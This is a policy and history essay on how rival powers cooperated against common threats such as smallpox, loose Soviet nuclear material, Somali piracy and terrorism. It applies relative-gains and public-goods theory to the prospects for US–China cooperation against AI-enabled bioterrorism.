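# How rival powers have cooperated against shared threats, and what it implies for AI-enabled bioterrorism

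## The question and the five cases

Rival cooperation is joint or coordinated action by states that go on competing with or threatening each other in other fields. In the best-known example, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the World Health Organization (WHO) campaign that eradicated smallpox, while aiming nuclear weapons at each other and backing opposite sides in wars across the Third World. The Americans gave much of the money and the Soviets most of the vaccine. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, calls the campaign arguably the most successful superpower collaboration of the Cold War.

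Smallpox was a common threat, meaning a danger to both rivals that comes from nature or a third party. Rival governments have since worked together against other common threats, including poorly guarded nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, Somali pirates and terrorist networks. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that the United States and China now face another. In 2024 Heslop and Keep, in *2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio Weapons*, urged the two governments to begin their talks on AI with the tools that help people build biological and chemical weapons, since neither government wants terrorists to have such tools.

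That proposal assumes that states which arm against each other can still act together against a shared danger, and that what worked against smallpox or loose plutonium would help against a terrorist with an AI system. Both assumptions are disputed. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the campaign as a practical example of how competing powers can find common ground. Bruce Jones (2021) covers much of the same history in *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, and concludes that the great powers' interests align closely only in extreme cases. He points to COVID-19, which threatened everyone and set the top powers quarrelling. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, the Chinese scholar Zheng Lefeng doubts that the methods that kept nuclear weapons from terrorists can be applied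 to AI, because AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy.

### What AI-enabled bioterrorism means

A non-state actor is a person or group, such as a terrorist cell or pirate crew, that acts for no government. After an attack, it may be hard to tell whether the attacker fits this definition. Jones gives the example of DarkSide, the hacking group that attacked the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. He argues that if Washington believed Russian intelligence was behind such a group, it would respond with deterrence rather than a joint investigation, but that an attack by Somali or Filipino cybercriminals could well bring the powers together. Kyle Chan, an American contributor to the Brookings essays, adds that an attacker may disguise where an attack came from so that one country blames the other. A common threat can therefore look like a hostile act by the rival until the attacker is identified.

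AI-enabled bioterrorism is an attack in which a non-state actor uses a biological agent with material help from an AI system. The definition excludes laboratory accidents, secret government weapons programmes (even those that use AI heavily), and attacks by people who had access to a chatbot but got no material help from it.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as web search. A student who learns from a chatbot what a textbook would have taught just as quickly gains no uplift, while a novice who gets past a step that normally takes years of training gains a great deal. Chan describes two routes to uplift in biology. General AI models can give non-experts planning and instruction, and specialised biological design tools can help more capable users engineer new organisms. Researchers run experiments to try to measure how much uplift current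 systems provide. Qi Haotian, who also wrote for the Brookings collection, warns against treating uplift as the whole danger. In his view, AI-assisted biological design becomes most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how spreads online.

The Brookings essays come out of a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The essays show that American and Chinese specialists can describe the danger in much the same words, but they do not commit either government to anything.

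### How this differs from arms control

In arms control, rivals agree not to build, keep or deploy some weapon that they might want to use against each other. Each has to worry that the other is cheating, so verification tends to dominate the bargaining. Cooperation against a common threat is aimed at somebody else and leaves the rivals' own arsenals alone. Zheng applies this distinction to AI, writing that the objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is not arms control either, since it sets no limits and provides for no verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains.

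In practice the two activities overlap. Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme begun in 1991 and usually called Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who wrote the law, paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. It was meant to keep those weapons away from third parties, but the work took place at Russian military sites and some of it destroyed Russian missiles. Smallpox was also less purely a common threat than it seemed at the time. The Soviet Union was a partner in the eradication campaign, but in 1992 a senior official of its biological warfare programme revealed that Moscow had developed a highly lethal strain of the virus as a weapon and stored large amounts of it, according to Not Even Past, a history website.

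The overlap may matter more for AI, because a rule about what AI models may tell the public about pathogens also regulates a rival's most valuable industry. A commentary for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, cautions that China might enter negotiations on AI limits to slow American progress. Michael O'Hanlon writes in the Brookings essays that verification would also be difficult. Biological laboratories and computers are not large, distinctive sites like missile silos, which inspectors can count, and states have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Jones wants governments to borrow from arms control and treat even disease and climate as negotiations between parties that distrust each other and check each other's compliance. His advice concerns method, though, and arms control still has a different aim from cooperation against a shared threat. A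 shared system for detecting outbreaks can include inspections without limiting anyone's weapons.

### The cases

These five cases are the closest precedents for AI-enabled bioterrorism because the danger in each came from a disease, unguarded weapons material or a violent group.

| Case | Dates | Rivals | Danger | Form of cooperation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | 1958–1980 | United States, Soviet Union | A disease that still killed about two million people a year in 1967 | A WHO campaign with American funds and staff and Soviet vaccine | Success: the last natural case came in 1977 and the WHO certified eradication |
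| Nunn–Lugar | 1991–2014 | United States, Russia | Theft or loss of former Soviet weapons and nuclear material | American payment for security and dismantlement at Russian sites | The main agreement lapsed in June 2013; Russia stopped most remaining work in December 2014 |
| Center of Excellence and earlier laboratory exchanges | Exchanges in the 1990s; centre opened in 2016 | United States, China | Theft of nuclear material | Direct work between weapons laboratories, later a jointly built training centre near Beijing | The exchanges stopped in the late 1990s amid American accusations of espionage; the centre has had no formal end |
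| Somali piracy | From 2008 | United States, China, with Russia and others | Attacks on merchant ships near the Gulf of Aden | Parallel patrols, shared information, occasional joint drills | No formal end; still running in 2021, with growing American suspicion |
| Counterterrorism | From 2001 | United States, China | Islamist terrorist networks after the September 11 attacks | Some joint intelligence operations and public statements of support | It broke down |

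The starting date for the piracy case is debatable. Jones counts from 2005, while The Carter Center puts the turning point in 2008, when attacks from Somalia became urgent enough to bring in navies from outside the region. I think 2008 fits the two rivals better because their cooperation at sea began then.

Other authors have chosen quite different cases. *China-U.S. Strategic Collaboration* (2021), from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), uses four: the common front against Soviet expansion, China's entry into the World Trade Organization, the global financial crisis and the Paris climate agreement. These were large political bargains, and none concerned a disease or a violent group. They are more useful for understanding how the two countries' leaders reach agreement than how their scientists, guards and sailors work together afterwards.

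The choice of cases is also biased, because cooperation began in all five. They can help explain why it lasted or collapsed, but they offer little evidence of how often rivals never start cooperating. Jones gives some examples where cooperation did not begin. The United States and the Soviet Union did not treat India's or Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme as a common concern, and China resisted international involvement in the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 because the disease had begun on its own territory.

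### What the evidence consists of

Historians know the smallpox campaign best. Manela worked from WHO files in Geneva and American government archives, so he could check participants' later accounts against the letters and memoranda officials wrote to each other at the time. Donald Henderson, the American who ran the campaign, remembered the partnership with Moscow as nearly untroubled. Manela judges that Henderson may have overstated this, since the documents show a relationship "more fraught and fragile" than the memoir does. These sources reveal more about American motives than Soviet ones.

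The evidence on Nunn–Lugar is mostly budgets, tallies of dismantled weapons, and audits. These administrative records show where the money went more clearly than whether it prevented a theft. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* notes that members of Congress questioned both the metrics used to measure progress and Russia's willingness to open its weapons facilities.

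The evidence on the Center of Excellence and the laboratory exchanges comes largely from people who took part. They know details that budgets don't include, such as what a visiting scientist was allowed to see. But they also have reason to think well of projects they spent years on, and few outsiders can contradict them.

Shipping bodies and navies log pirate attacks and ship movements, so anyone can plot one against the other. But those figures alone are not enough to separate the effect of American and Chinese patrols from that of everything else that changed off Somalia in those years.

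The evidence on counterterrorism is the thinnest of the five cases, because intelligence services publish little about joint work. Jones reports that the United States and China ran joint intelligence operations against Uyghurs based in Afghanistan, but only in one sentence, without an endnote. Chan says only that the two countries cooperated on counterterrorism "to a limited degree".

### Three meanings of "it worked"

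When people say that cooperation between rivals worked, they may mean that the danger shrank, that the cooperation lasted, or that the rivals' relations improved. A case can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another.

Potential victims care most about whether the danger shrank. The answer is clearest for smallpox, which went from killing two million people a year to killing none. It is less clear for Nunn–Lugar. Graham Allison, then director of Harvard's Belfer Center, observed that no nuclear weapon had turned up outside the control of its Russian custodians, although Dick Cheney had once predicted 250. The Arms Control Association credits the programme with eliminating or better protecting most of Russia's Soviet-era weapons of mass destruction. Both statements are consistent with a programme that prevented disaster, but Allison's observation could also mean that Cheney's estimate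 was far too high. Piracy shows that a danger can shrink and return. CIMSEC's *Beyond Competition* counts nearly 1,000 vessels attacked by Somali pirates between 2005 and 2012, and five years later CNAS (2017) warned that piracy might be re-emerging. An agreement on bioterrorism will be harder to judge than Nunn–Lugar, because large attacks are so rare that a decade without one would prove very little about whether the agreement worked.

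A fair test of whether cooperation lasted is whether the joint work continued for as long as the danger did. The smallpox campaign passes, since it stopped because it had finished, but Nunn–Lugar does not. According to the Belfer Center, the United States and Russia had completed substantial security upgrades at Russian nuclear warhead sites before the 2013 cutoff, but planned work on training, testing and maintenance never happened. Russia ended most of the remaining work in December 2014, leaving improvements incomplete at eight sites holding weapons-usable material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). That same month, the US Congress also voted to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear material security in Russia.

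The claim that relations improved is the most ambitious and has the weakest support. In *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez (2017) suggested that the Cold War record of joint research could help ease new strains between Washington and Moscow. Jones argues instead that decades of joint work on disease did almost nothing to reduce tension, and he notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis fell between the two countries' collaboration on polio vaccine and their joint effort on smallpox. Counter-piracy cooperation also coincided with tension elsewhere. The Center for American Progress recounts that in 2013 American and Chinese helicopters landed on each other's destroyers during counter-piracy drills. That same year, Erickson and Strange contrasted the calm of the Gulf of Aden with mounting tension in the East and South China Seas.

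Relations and cooperation both improved in the smallpox case, but the political thaw came first and helped make the cooperation possible. The Soviet Union proposed smallpox eradication in 1958, after Nikita Khrushchev had adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West.

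## What theory predicts about rivals who share a danger

Two rivals who face the same danger may fail to act together even though both want it gone. Each may hope that the other will do the work, and may also fear that a joint effort will leave the other side stronger. Economists who study public goods have written mostly about the first problem, free-riding, while political scientists have argued since the 1980s about the second.

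### Absolute gains and repeated games

No authority above governments can make them keep their promises to each other, a condition that international relations scholars call anarchy. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a policy that rewards everyone when all cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not". The usual model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

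Suppose, for example, that a counter-piracy patrol costs the country that sends it 3 units a year and provides safety worth 2 units to each of two countries (the numbers are invented). If both countries send patrols, each gets 4 units of safety at a cost of 3, a net gain of 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each government does better by keeping its ships at home, whatever the other does, so neither sends a patrol and both miss a gain of 1.

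The answer changes if the two governments face the same choice every year. Axelrod (2000) explains that players who don't know when a game will end have a reason to cooperate on the basis of reciprocity, even if they care only about themselves, an effect he calls the shadow of the future. His best-known reciprocal strategy, Tit for Tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Under a harsher rule, a government that skips its patrols loses the arrangement for good, so it gains 2 once and nothing afterwards. If it values each year's gain at a fraction w of the previous year's, keeping the arrangement is worth 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w), which is more than 2 when w is above 0.5.

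Reciprocity works only if each side can see what the other has done. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help by supplying information and linking present promises to future dealings. They may also make it easier for rivals to be seen working together. Jones describes bodies such as the WHO as a "cutout between the powers". Washington and Moscow, for example, had the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor nuclear programmes, so neither had to follow the other's lead.

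Axelrod and Keohane assume that a state cares how much it will gain from a deal, which scholars call its absolute gain. If governments care only about that, rivals who face a common threat should have good prospects for cooperation, provided they expect to keep dealing with each other and can check what the other does. But expecting to deal with each other for a long time can also delay agreement, because states have reason to hold out for better terms when a deal will last.

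### Grieco's objection

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that this account leaves out relative gains, meaning how much a state gains from a deal compared with its rival. He drew on Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" because a state that takes two-thirds of the benefit might use it to damage or destroy its partner. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind, even if they don't all want to get ahead.

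He expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value of the deal to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. The state should join if U is above zero. When k is 0, only its own gain counts.

If a deal brings a state 4 units and its rival 10, the gap is 6 and the state's utility is U = 4 − 6k, where k is the weight it gives to the gap. A state with a k of 0.5 gets a U of 1 and joins, while one with a k of 0.8 gets −0.8 and refuses, although the deal would have left it 4 units better off. The break-even k is 4/6, or about 0.67. If both sides gain 4, the gap is zero and k has no effect, so even a very suspicious government should accept.

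The general break-even point is V/(W − V), which depends only on the ratio between the two gains. A deal worth 40 to one side and 100 to the other has the same break-even point, 0.67, as a deal worth 4 and 10. A graver danger therefore doesn't make cooperation easier if it raises both sides' gains in the same proportion.

Grieco's verbal argument is stricter than his formula. He wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, even one that brings it large gains, if it expects its partners to gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed the mismatch using a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. With a k of 0.7, U is 0.5, so under the formula the first state should join, although its partner gains more than twice as much.

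Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The formula can accommodate this if V includes the disaster that the state avoids. Suppose the rival always gets an extra 6 units from the joint work, on top of the safety that both enjoy. If the safety is worth 4 to each, cooperation requires a k below 0.67. If it is worth 100 to each, k can be as high as about 16.7. A more severe danger therefore makes cooperation easier when the rival's extra advantage stays the same size. This is one way to explain Jones's conclusion that the great powers' interests align closely only in extreme cases.

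### Why some dangers are easier than others

Lowering a danger that falls equally on both rivals is the easiest case, because V and W are then the same. Safety from a disease also differs from most things that states quarrel over, because a country that gets rid of smallpox leaves no less safety for its neighbours. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which draws on the political scientists R. Harrison Wagner and Robert Powell, argues that all gains are relative, since any good worth fighting over can be divided. That is convincing for territory or access to markets, but not for safety from disease.

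Governments still have to divide the cost, however, which can make their gains unequal again. If safety is worth 4 to each side and one side pays the full cost of 3, the payer gains 1 and its rival gains 4. The payer should then refuse if its k is above 0.33. Few dangers threaten both sides equally, either. Jones notes that a rapid worldwide move away from fossil fuels would wreck the Russian economy, so Moscow has more to fear from climate policy than from climate change. Similarly, a government that could vaccinate its whole population quickly would gain less from preventing an epidemic than one that could not.

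Joint work can also teach the rival something useful, which raises W. Suppose a project makes each side safer by 4 units and also gives the rival know-how worth 6 to its armed forces. The rival's total gain is then 10, so what was the easiest case becomes the deal that a state with a k of 0.8 refuses. Jones reports that the US Navy has come to believe China used the patrols off Somalia to train its navy for operations far from home. Tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen could raise the same worry, since the testers may learn how capable a rival's model is and how its safeguards work.

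Governments can sometimes even out unequal gains by paying the side that gains less. Grieco cites the special subsidies that drew Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, and Sweden's offer to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely have supported Norwegian industry. In the example above, a payment of 3 from the rival would leave each side with 7, so k would no longer matter.

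### How widely the objection applies

Grieco's own evidence came mostly from trade between allies. In *Cooperation among Nations*, he studied the codes on non-tariff barriers that governments negotiated in the Tokyo Round of trade talks. He held that even allies worry about who gains more, so k is above zero between them, and enemies should worry more. Other scholars expected the problem in fewer situations. By Grieco's account, Keohane expected it only where states pursue goods such as status, which one can gain only if another loses, and Charles Lipson expected it only in security relationships. Even Lipson's narrower view would cover the United States and China when they discuss biological weapons.

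Grieco also wrote that to show their theory was better, his opponents should look for cooperation in military dealings between East and West, where it was least likely. Nunn–Lugar comes closer to meeting that test than a trade agreement does, although the Cold War was ending when the program began.

Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors, partly because two states that both gain from a deal can pull ahead of everyone else. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, disputes this for public goods, citing its author's master's dissertation. The objection is plausible, because outsiders also benefit from a public good without contributing to it. Snidal's result is also least reassuring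 where two countries measure themselves mainly against each other, as Washington and Beijing now do.

### Barrett's types of public good

A global public good is a benefit that reaches every country, whether or not that country helped provide it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by how countries' efforts combine to produce them.

Some goods depend on the best single effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, and a second attempt adds nothing. Others depend on the weakest link, so everyone is only as safe as the least protected participant. Still others depend on the sum of all efforts, as with cuts in carbon emissions, where each tonne counts the same wherever it comes from.

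Rivals have less temptation to cheat when safety depends on both of them than they do in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries must each spend 1 unit on guarding dangerous material, and each gains 4 if both do so but nothing if either fails. If both guard their material, each comes out 3 ahead. If one shirks while the other doesn't, the shirker gets nothing and its rival loses 1 unit, so a country has a reason to shirk only if it values its rival's loss. In Grieco's formula that loss is worth k to the shirker, so shirking is the better choice only if k is above 3. This fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma.

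A concern for relative gains does more harm when protection depends on the sum of both sides' efforts, as it does with the patrols. A country that stays in port while its rival patrols gains 2 and sees the rival lose 1, so cheating is worth 2 + 3k. When k is 1, cheating is worth 5 and the arrangement holds only if w is at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 when k is 0. Where one country's effort is enough to protect both, the two sides may need no agreement. A country that spends 1 unit on a vaccine worth 4 to each side gains 3 and should go ahead unless its k is above 3.

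| Case | Main type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Weakest link | Virus that survived in one country could spread again to the rest |
| Nunn–Lugar | Weakest link | A thief needs only one badly guarded site |
| Center of Excellence and laboratory exchanges | Weakest link | Training and technical help matter most at the least protected sites |
| Somali piracy | Sum of efforts | Each extra ship can escort more merchant vessels or watch more water |
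| Counterterrorism | Mixed | One agency's tip can stop a plot, but one safe haven can undo the work of many countries |

The cases do not fit these categories perfectly. The smallpox campaign also needed a large total supply of vaccine, and because pirates can move to waters that nobody patrols, the least protected stretch of sea matters more than the total number of ships. Weakest-link goods also give a rich country a selfish reason to pay for a poorer country's contribution. American money for locks and fences at Russian nuclear sites protected Americans, because stolen Russian plutonium could have been used to attack an American city.

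AI-enabled bioterrorism combines all three types. Preventing an attack is mostly a weakest-link problem. If one company releases a highly capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, other companies' restrictions do little to stop a terrorist who can use that model instead. The same goes for synthesis screening, in which makers of DNA and RNA check their customers and orders, because a buyer whom one firm turns away can try another that doesn't check. Monitoring for outbreaks is closer to a sum of efforts, since each additional site improves the odds of an early warning. Developing a vaccine once an outbreak has started depends mainly on the best single effort, though making enough doses does not.

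On prevention, then, AI-enabled bioterrorism resembles smallpox and loose nuclear material more than it resembles piracy. But a deal between Washington and Beijing can strengthen only the links those two governments control, and the weakest link may be a company or laboratory in a third country. Restrictions may also cost more than the 1 unit in the guarding example. If a country values the added safety at 4 and expects to lose 5 in sales by restricting its models, it will refuse the deal at any k of zero or more, unless the deal leaves its rival even worse off.

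### Predictions

These arguments lead to five predictions that the historical cases can test, though five cases are too few to rule out chance.

1. Rivals should cooperate most readily when a danger threatens both about equally. Where one is much more exposed, the other should hold back unless it receives some compensation.
2. Cooperation should shrink or stop when one government concludes that the other is learning militarily or commercially valuable things from it, even if the danger remains.
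3. When relations worsen, k rises, so projects with lopsided benefits should end before projects with equal ones.
4. Weakest-link projects should survive hostility better than those that pool efforts, and the richer side should be willing to pay for the poorer side's protection.
5. Cooperation should weaken when either side expects it to end soon or can no longer see whether the other is doing its part.

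The third prediction assumes that the rivals' wider relationship determines k. But functionalist writers such as David Mitrany expected technical cooperation to spread trust into other fields, which would lower k over time.

### What the theory leaves open

Nobody has a direct measure of k for a real pair of rivals. Observers can only infer it from what governments do, so using it to explain the same behaviour would be circular. If a state accepts the deal worth 4 to itself and 10 to its rival, its k is below 0.67, and if it refuses, its k is at least 0.67, provided that the estimates of 4 and 10 are right. Grieco compared k to a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which represents how strongly one state feels it must match increases in another's weapons. Researchers might estimate Richardson's coefficient from military budgets, but a government that matches its rival missile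 for missile may still be willing to share vaccine.

The gains are just as hard to measure. Lives saved and naval experience have no common unit, and officials in one government may disagree about both. In the patrol case, an admiral might think that China's navy gains 6 units of training, while a diplomat thinks it gains 1. With shared safety worth 4, the admiral's threshold is 0.67 and the diplomat's is 4, so the two could have the same k and reach opposite conclusions.

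The formula also leaves out domestic politics, because it treats each state as a single decision-maker. Jones recounts that when John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, quickly agreed a joint statement with his Chinese counterpart in 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* complained that he had "kowtowed". Jones contrasts this with the financial crisis of 2008, when leaders looked past who would gain or lose more. He credits the speed of the crisis and the secretive channels between central banks, which kept opponents at home from interfering, but adds that Washington and Beijing were on relatively good terms at the time. It is unclear from the episode whether k was low or the officials had more freedom to ignore it.

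## Smallpox eradication: archives and the official history

Both superpowers had eliminated smallpox at home before the worldwide campaign began, the Soviet Union by 1936. Each still feared that a traveller would bring the virus back, so the two rivals faced about the same danger. By Grieco's formula, that is the easiest case for cooperation, yet the United States took seven years to decide to support the campaign the Soviet Union had proposed.

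Besides Manela's archival article, the main source on those years is the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), by the virologist Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson, Isao Arita, Zdeněk Ježek and Ivan Ladnyi. Its chapter *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* covers the funding, and *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme* covers the vaccine. The history is the most detailed source, but several of its authors had run the programme it describes.

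### A proposal without money

Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. Its most common form killed about a third of its victims. The virus passed directly from person to person and had no animal host. Almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, people without symptoms did not spread it, and survivors were immune for life. If every chain of infection stopped, the virus could return only from a laboratory.

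Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradication in May 1958, when the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, met in Minneapolis. Travellers still brought hundreds of cases a year into the Soviet Union from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Countries that did not border infected ones also had to keep vaccinating, because air travel was growing. Zhdanov argued that one worldwide campaign would cost less than endless national ones. He wanted to vaccinate whole populations, by compulsion where possible, and expected to finish within ten years. According to *Development of the Global Programme, 1958-1966*, another chapter of the official history, he cited his own country as proof that compulsory vaccination could stop the disease even in a very large population.

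*A Healthy Dose of Realism* (Smith, 2020) recounts that the first head of the WHO had already suggested eradication in 1953 and that member states had rejected it as too complicated. This time the Assembly agreed but voted no special funds. The United States was paying heavily for a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviets had no role, and American delegates stayed silent when the Assembly returned to smallpox in 1959. For several years the smallpox programme had between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field. Soviet delegates complained about this every year.

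By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. In 1962 an official of the US Public Health Service asked fellow specialists which disease to attack next, and several named smallpox. One wrote that eradicating smallpox was "almost certainly" possible, but eradicating malaria only "perhaps" so. The letters, which Manela found in American archives, show that the experts had changed their minds about three years before the government did.

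In 1965 the Vietnam War was hurting the American reputation in poorer countries, and the United Nations had declared an International Cooperation Year. President Lyndon Johnson's staff wanted something inexpensive and uncontroversial to announce. On 18 May Johnson said that the United States would work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975". American officials were already planning vaccination in West Africa. By Smith's account, Henderson, then at the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), had proposed a much larger programme there than his superiors wanted, expecting them to refuse it, but the White House accepted it.

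WHO director-general Marcolino Candau feared that a second failure, after malaria, would ruin the organisation. In 1966 he asked the Assembly for $2.4 million for smallpox, which raised the total WHO budget by an unusually large 16 percent. Rich countries tried to cut the budget, poorer ones supported it, and it passed by two votes, according to Healio (2013). Candau also insisted that an American run the programme, and Henderson moved to Geneva that autumn.

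### How the campaign worked

When the Intensified Programme began in 1967, smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries, most of them hot. Liquid vaccine lost its potency within days unless kept cold. Freeze-dried vaccine stayed potent for more than a month at tropical temperatures, and vaccinators added liquid just before use.

Many laboratories made poor freeze-dried vaccine. In 1967 the WHO surveyed every producer it could find. Of the 59 laboratories that replied, only 16 reported that their last three batches all still met the standard after four weeks at 37°C. The WHO therefore had laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada test vaccine from around the world. The testing laboratories passed 36 percent of the batches they received in 1967 and 94 percent in 1973, according to Fenner and colleagues. From 1968 vaccinators used a forked needle that held a drop of vaccine between its prongs.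 It needed a quarter of the usual amount of vaccine, and a villager could learn to use it in about 15 minutes.

Zhdanov's plan had relied on vaccinating nearly everyone. Henderson added surveillance and containment, which meant finding outbreaks quickly and vaccinating the people around them. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Clinics and hospitals reported every known case each week, and search teams looked for cases that nobody had reported.
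2. Investigators visited an outbreak and traced the people whom each patient might have infected.
3. Vaccinators immunised everyone within a certain distance, so that the virus ran out of people to infect.
4. Managers used the reports to decide where to send staff and vaccine next.

Containment suited smallpox because patients were easy to recognise. It also led managers to measure progress by counting cases and infected countries instead of vaccinations, which could rise while the disease kept spreading. Henderson (1987), in *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme*, listed measurable objectives and quality control among the campaign's main lessons.

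The surveillance method came from both sides of the Cold War. Henderson had learned it at the CDC under the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir. Its strongest supporter in Geneva was Karel Raška, who had developed similar ideas in communist Czechoslovakia and headed the WHO's communicable disease division.

Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, had the last natural case of smallpox in October 1977. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted its finding in May 1980.

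### What each side gave

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and goods, 1967–1979, at the value the donors gave | $25.0 million | $8.8 million |
| Part of this sent through the WHO's smallpox fund | $7.6 million, including $6.3 million in cash | $3.5 million, all in goods |
| Vaccine given directly to countries, 1958–1979 | Over 190 million doses | Over 1,400 million doses |
| Vaccine given through the WHO, 1967–1984 | 2.4 million doses | 298 million doses |
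| Staff | Henderson and more than 100 technical staff | Advisers and consultants on loan, including Ladnyi |
| Main laboratory | CDC, Atlanta | Research Institute for Viral Preparations, Moscow |

The American staff figure comes from CSIS, and most of the others come from Fenner and colleagues, who give no comparable total for Soviet staff. The American and Soviet staffs were both small compared with the more than 150,000 local health workers who did most of the work.

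Most of CSIS's funding figures agree with the official history once one knows what they include. Fenner and colleagues put international spending from 1967 to 1979 at about $98 million, of which the WHO's regular budget supplied about a third. CSIS's total of $64 million covers only donations from governments and private donors. Subtracting the American, Soviet and private donations leaves about $28 million from 40 countries, which matches CSIS's figures.

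CSIS's figure of $32 million for American spending is harder to match with the official history, which records just under $25 million. The lower figure leaves out American gifts before 1967 and the American share of the WHO's regular budget. A share of about a fifth would account for the $7 million difference. That is plausible because the United States was the largest contributor, but CSIS doesn't explain its figure.

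The Soviet contribution looks small in dollars, at little more than half of Sweden's $15.7 million, largely because donors set their own price for the vaccine they gave. They usually chose $10 to $16 per thousand doses, when it cost $30 to $40 to make in industrialised countries. Between 1967 and 1979 the Soviet Union gave roughly 700 million doses directly and 240 million through the WHO, which would have been worth $28 million to $38 million at Western production costs. Repricing American vaccine in the same way would raise the American total to nearly $30 million, so the two contributions were probably of similar size. Fenner and colleagues warn that their accounts look more precise than they are.

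The Soviet Union supplied most of the donated smallpox vaccine, but the dose figures don't show that it supplied most of the vaccine used. Manela credits it with nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used in the campaign. It sent out about 700 million of those doses between 1961 and 1966, before the Intensified Programme, and the WHO put some of the later ones into a reserve. Manela's two-billion total also doesn't seem to include all the vaccine that infected countries made themselves. By 1971 they were producing about 250 million doses a year, and in 1975 India alone made 141 million. Soviet vaccine mattered most in the early years, when few poor countries could make good vaccine.

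### An American head and faulty Soviet vaccine

Soviet officials objected when the WHO appointed Henderson, because the programme had been their idea and they thought a Russian should lead it. In May 1967 Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to keep supplying vaccine. By Henderson's account, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had "checked you out", found him honest and would support him fully. He could promise vaccine for only one year at a time, but added that Soviet factories tended to keep meeting a production quota once planners had set it.

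Henderson took care to credit the Soviet Union with the original proposal. In 1967 he travelled to Moscow to discuss the programme, and he helped Soviet officials choose candidates for posts in it. He briefed the Soviet and American delegations before each World Health Assembly, and he asked both countries' diplomats to press governments that were moving too slowly.

Some of the Soviet vaccine was substandard. According to the official history, a few batches tested before 1971 failed, as did a few Swiss batches in 1972, and both laboratories then corrected their methods. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, which Manela found in the WHO archive, Henderson told a senior colleague that such problems could be settled "quietly and effectively" and should "not be openly discussed". This spared the Soviets embarrassment and maintained the vaccine supply, but the surviving papers may therefore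 understate how often such problems occurred.

The arrangement depended on independent testing as well as tact. Laboratories in other countries checked the vaccine, so Henderson's evidence of a fault did not come from either superpower. This fits well with Robert Keohane's argument that institutions help states cooperate by supplying information.

### Testing the three factors

The CSIS study, written with the Brookings Institution, attributes the cooperation to three factors: the WHO gave the superpowers a place to work together, eradication served each one's interests, and health experts could work with little political interference. Manela's archival account supports all three, with qualifications.

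**The WHO as a platform.** Manela calls the WHO a neutral space where the superpowers could work together, and a neutral party they could credit when they would not have credited each other. He also shows that its leaders tried to keep the programme at a distance and that many of its regional officials doubted its value. Smith goes further, arguing that the WHO was too weak to do more than powerful states wanted, and that Washington and Moscow could have used another body if it had refused. His example, a health organisation of former French colonies in West Africa, would have been a poor substitute because it served one region and nothing suggests that the Soviets had any part in it.

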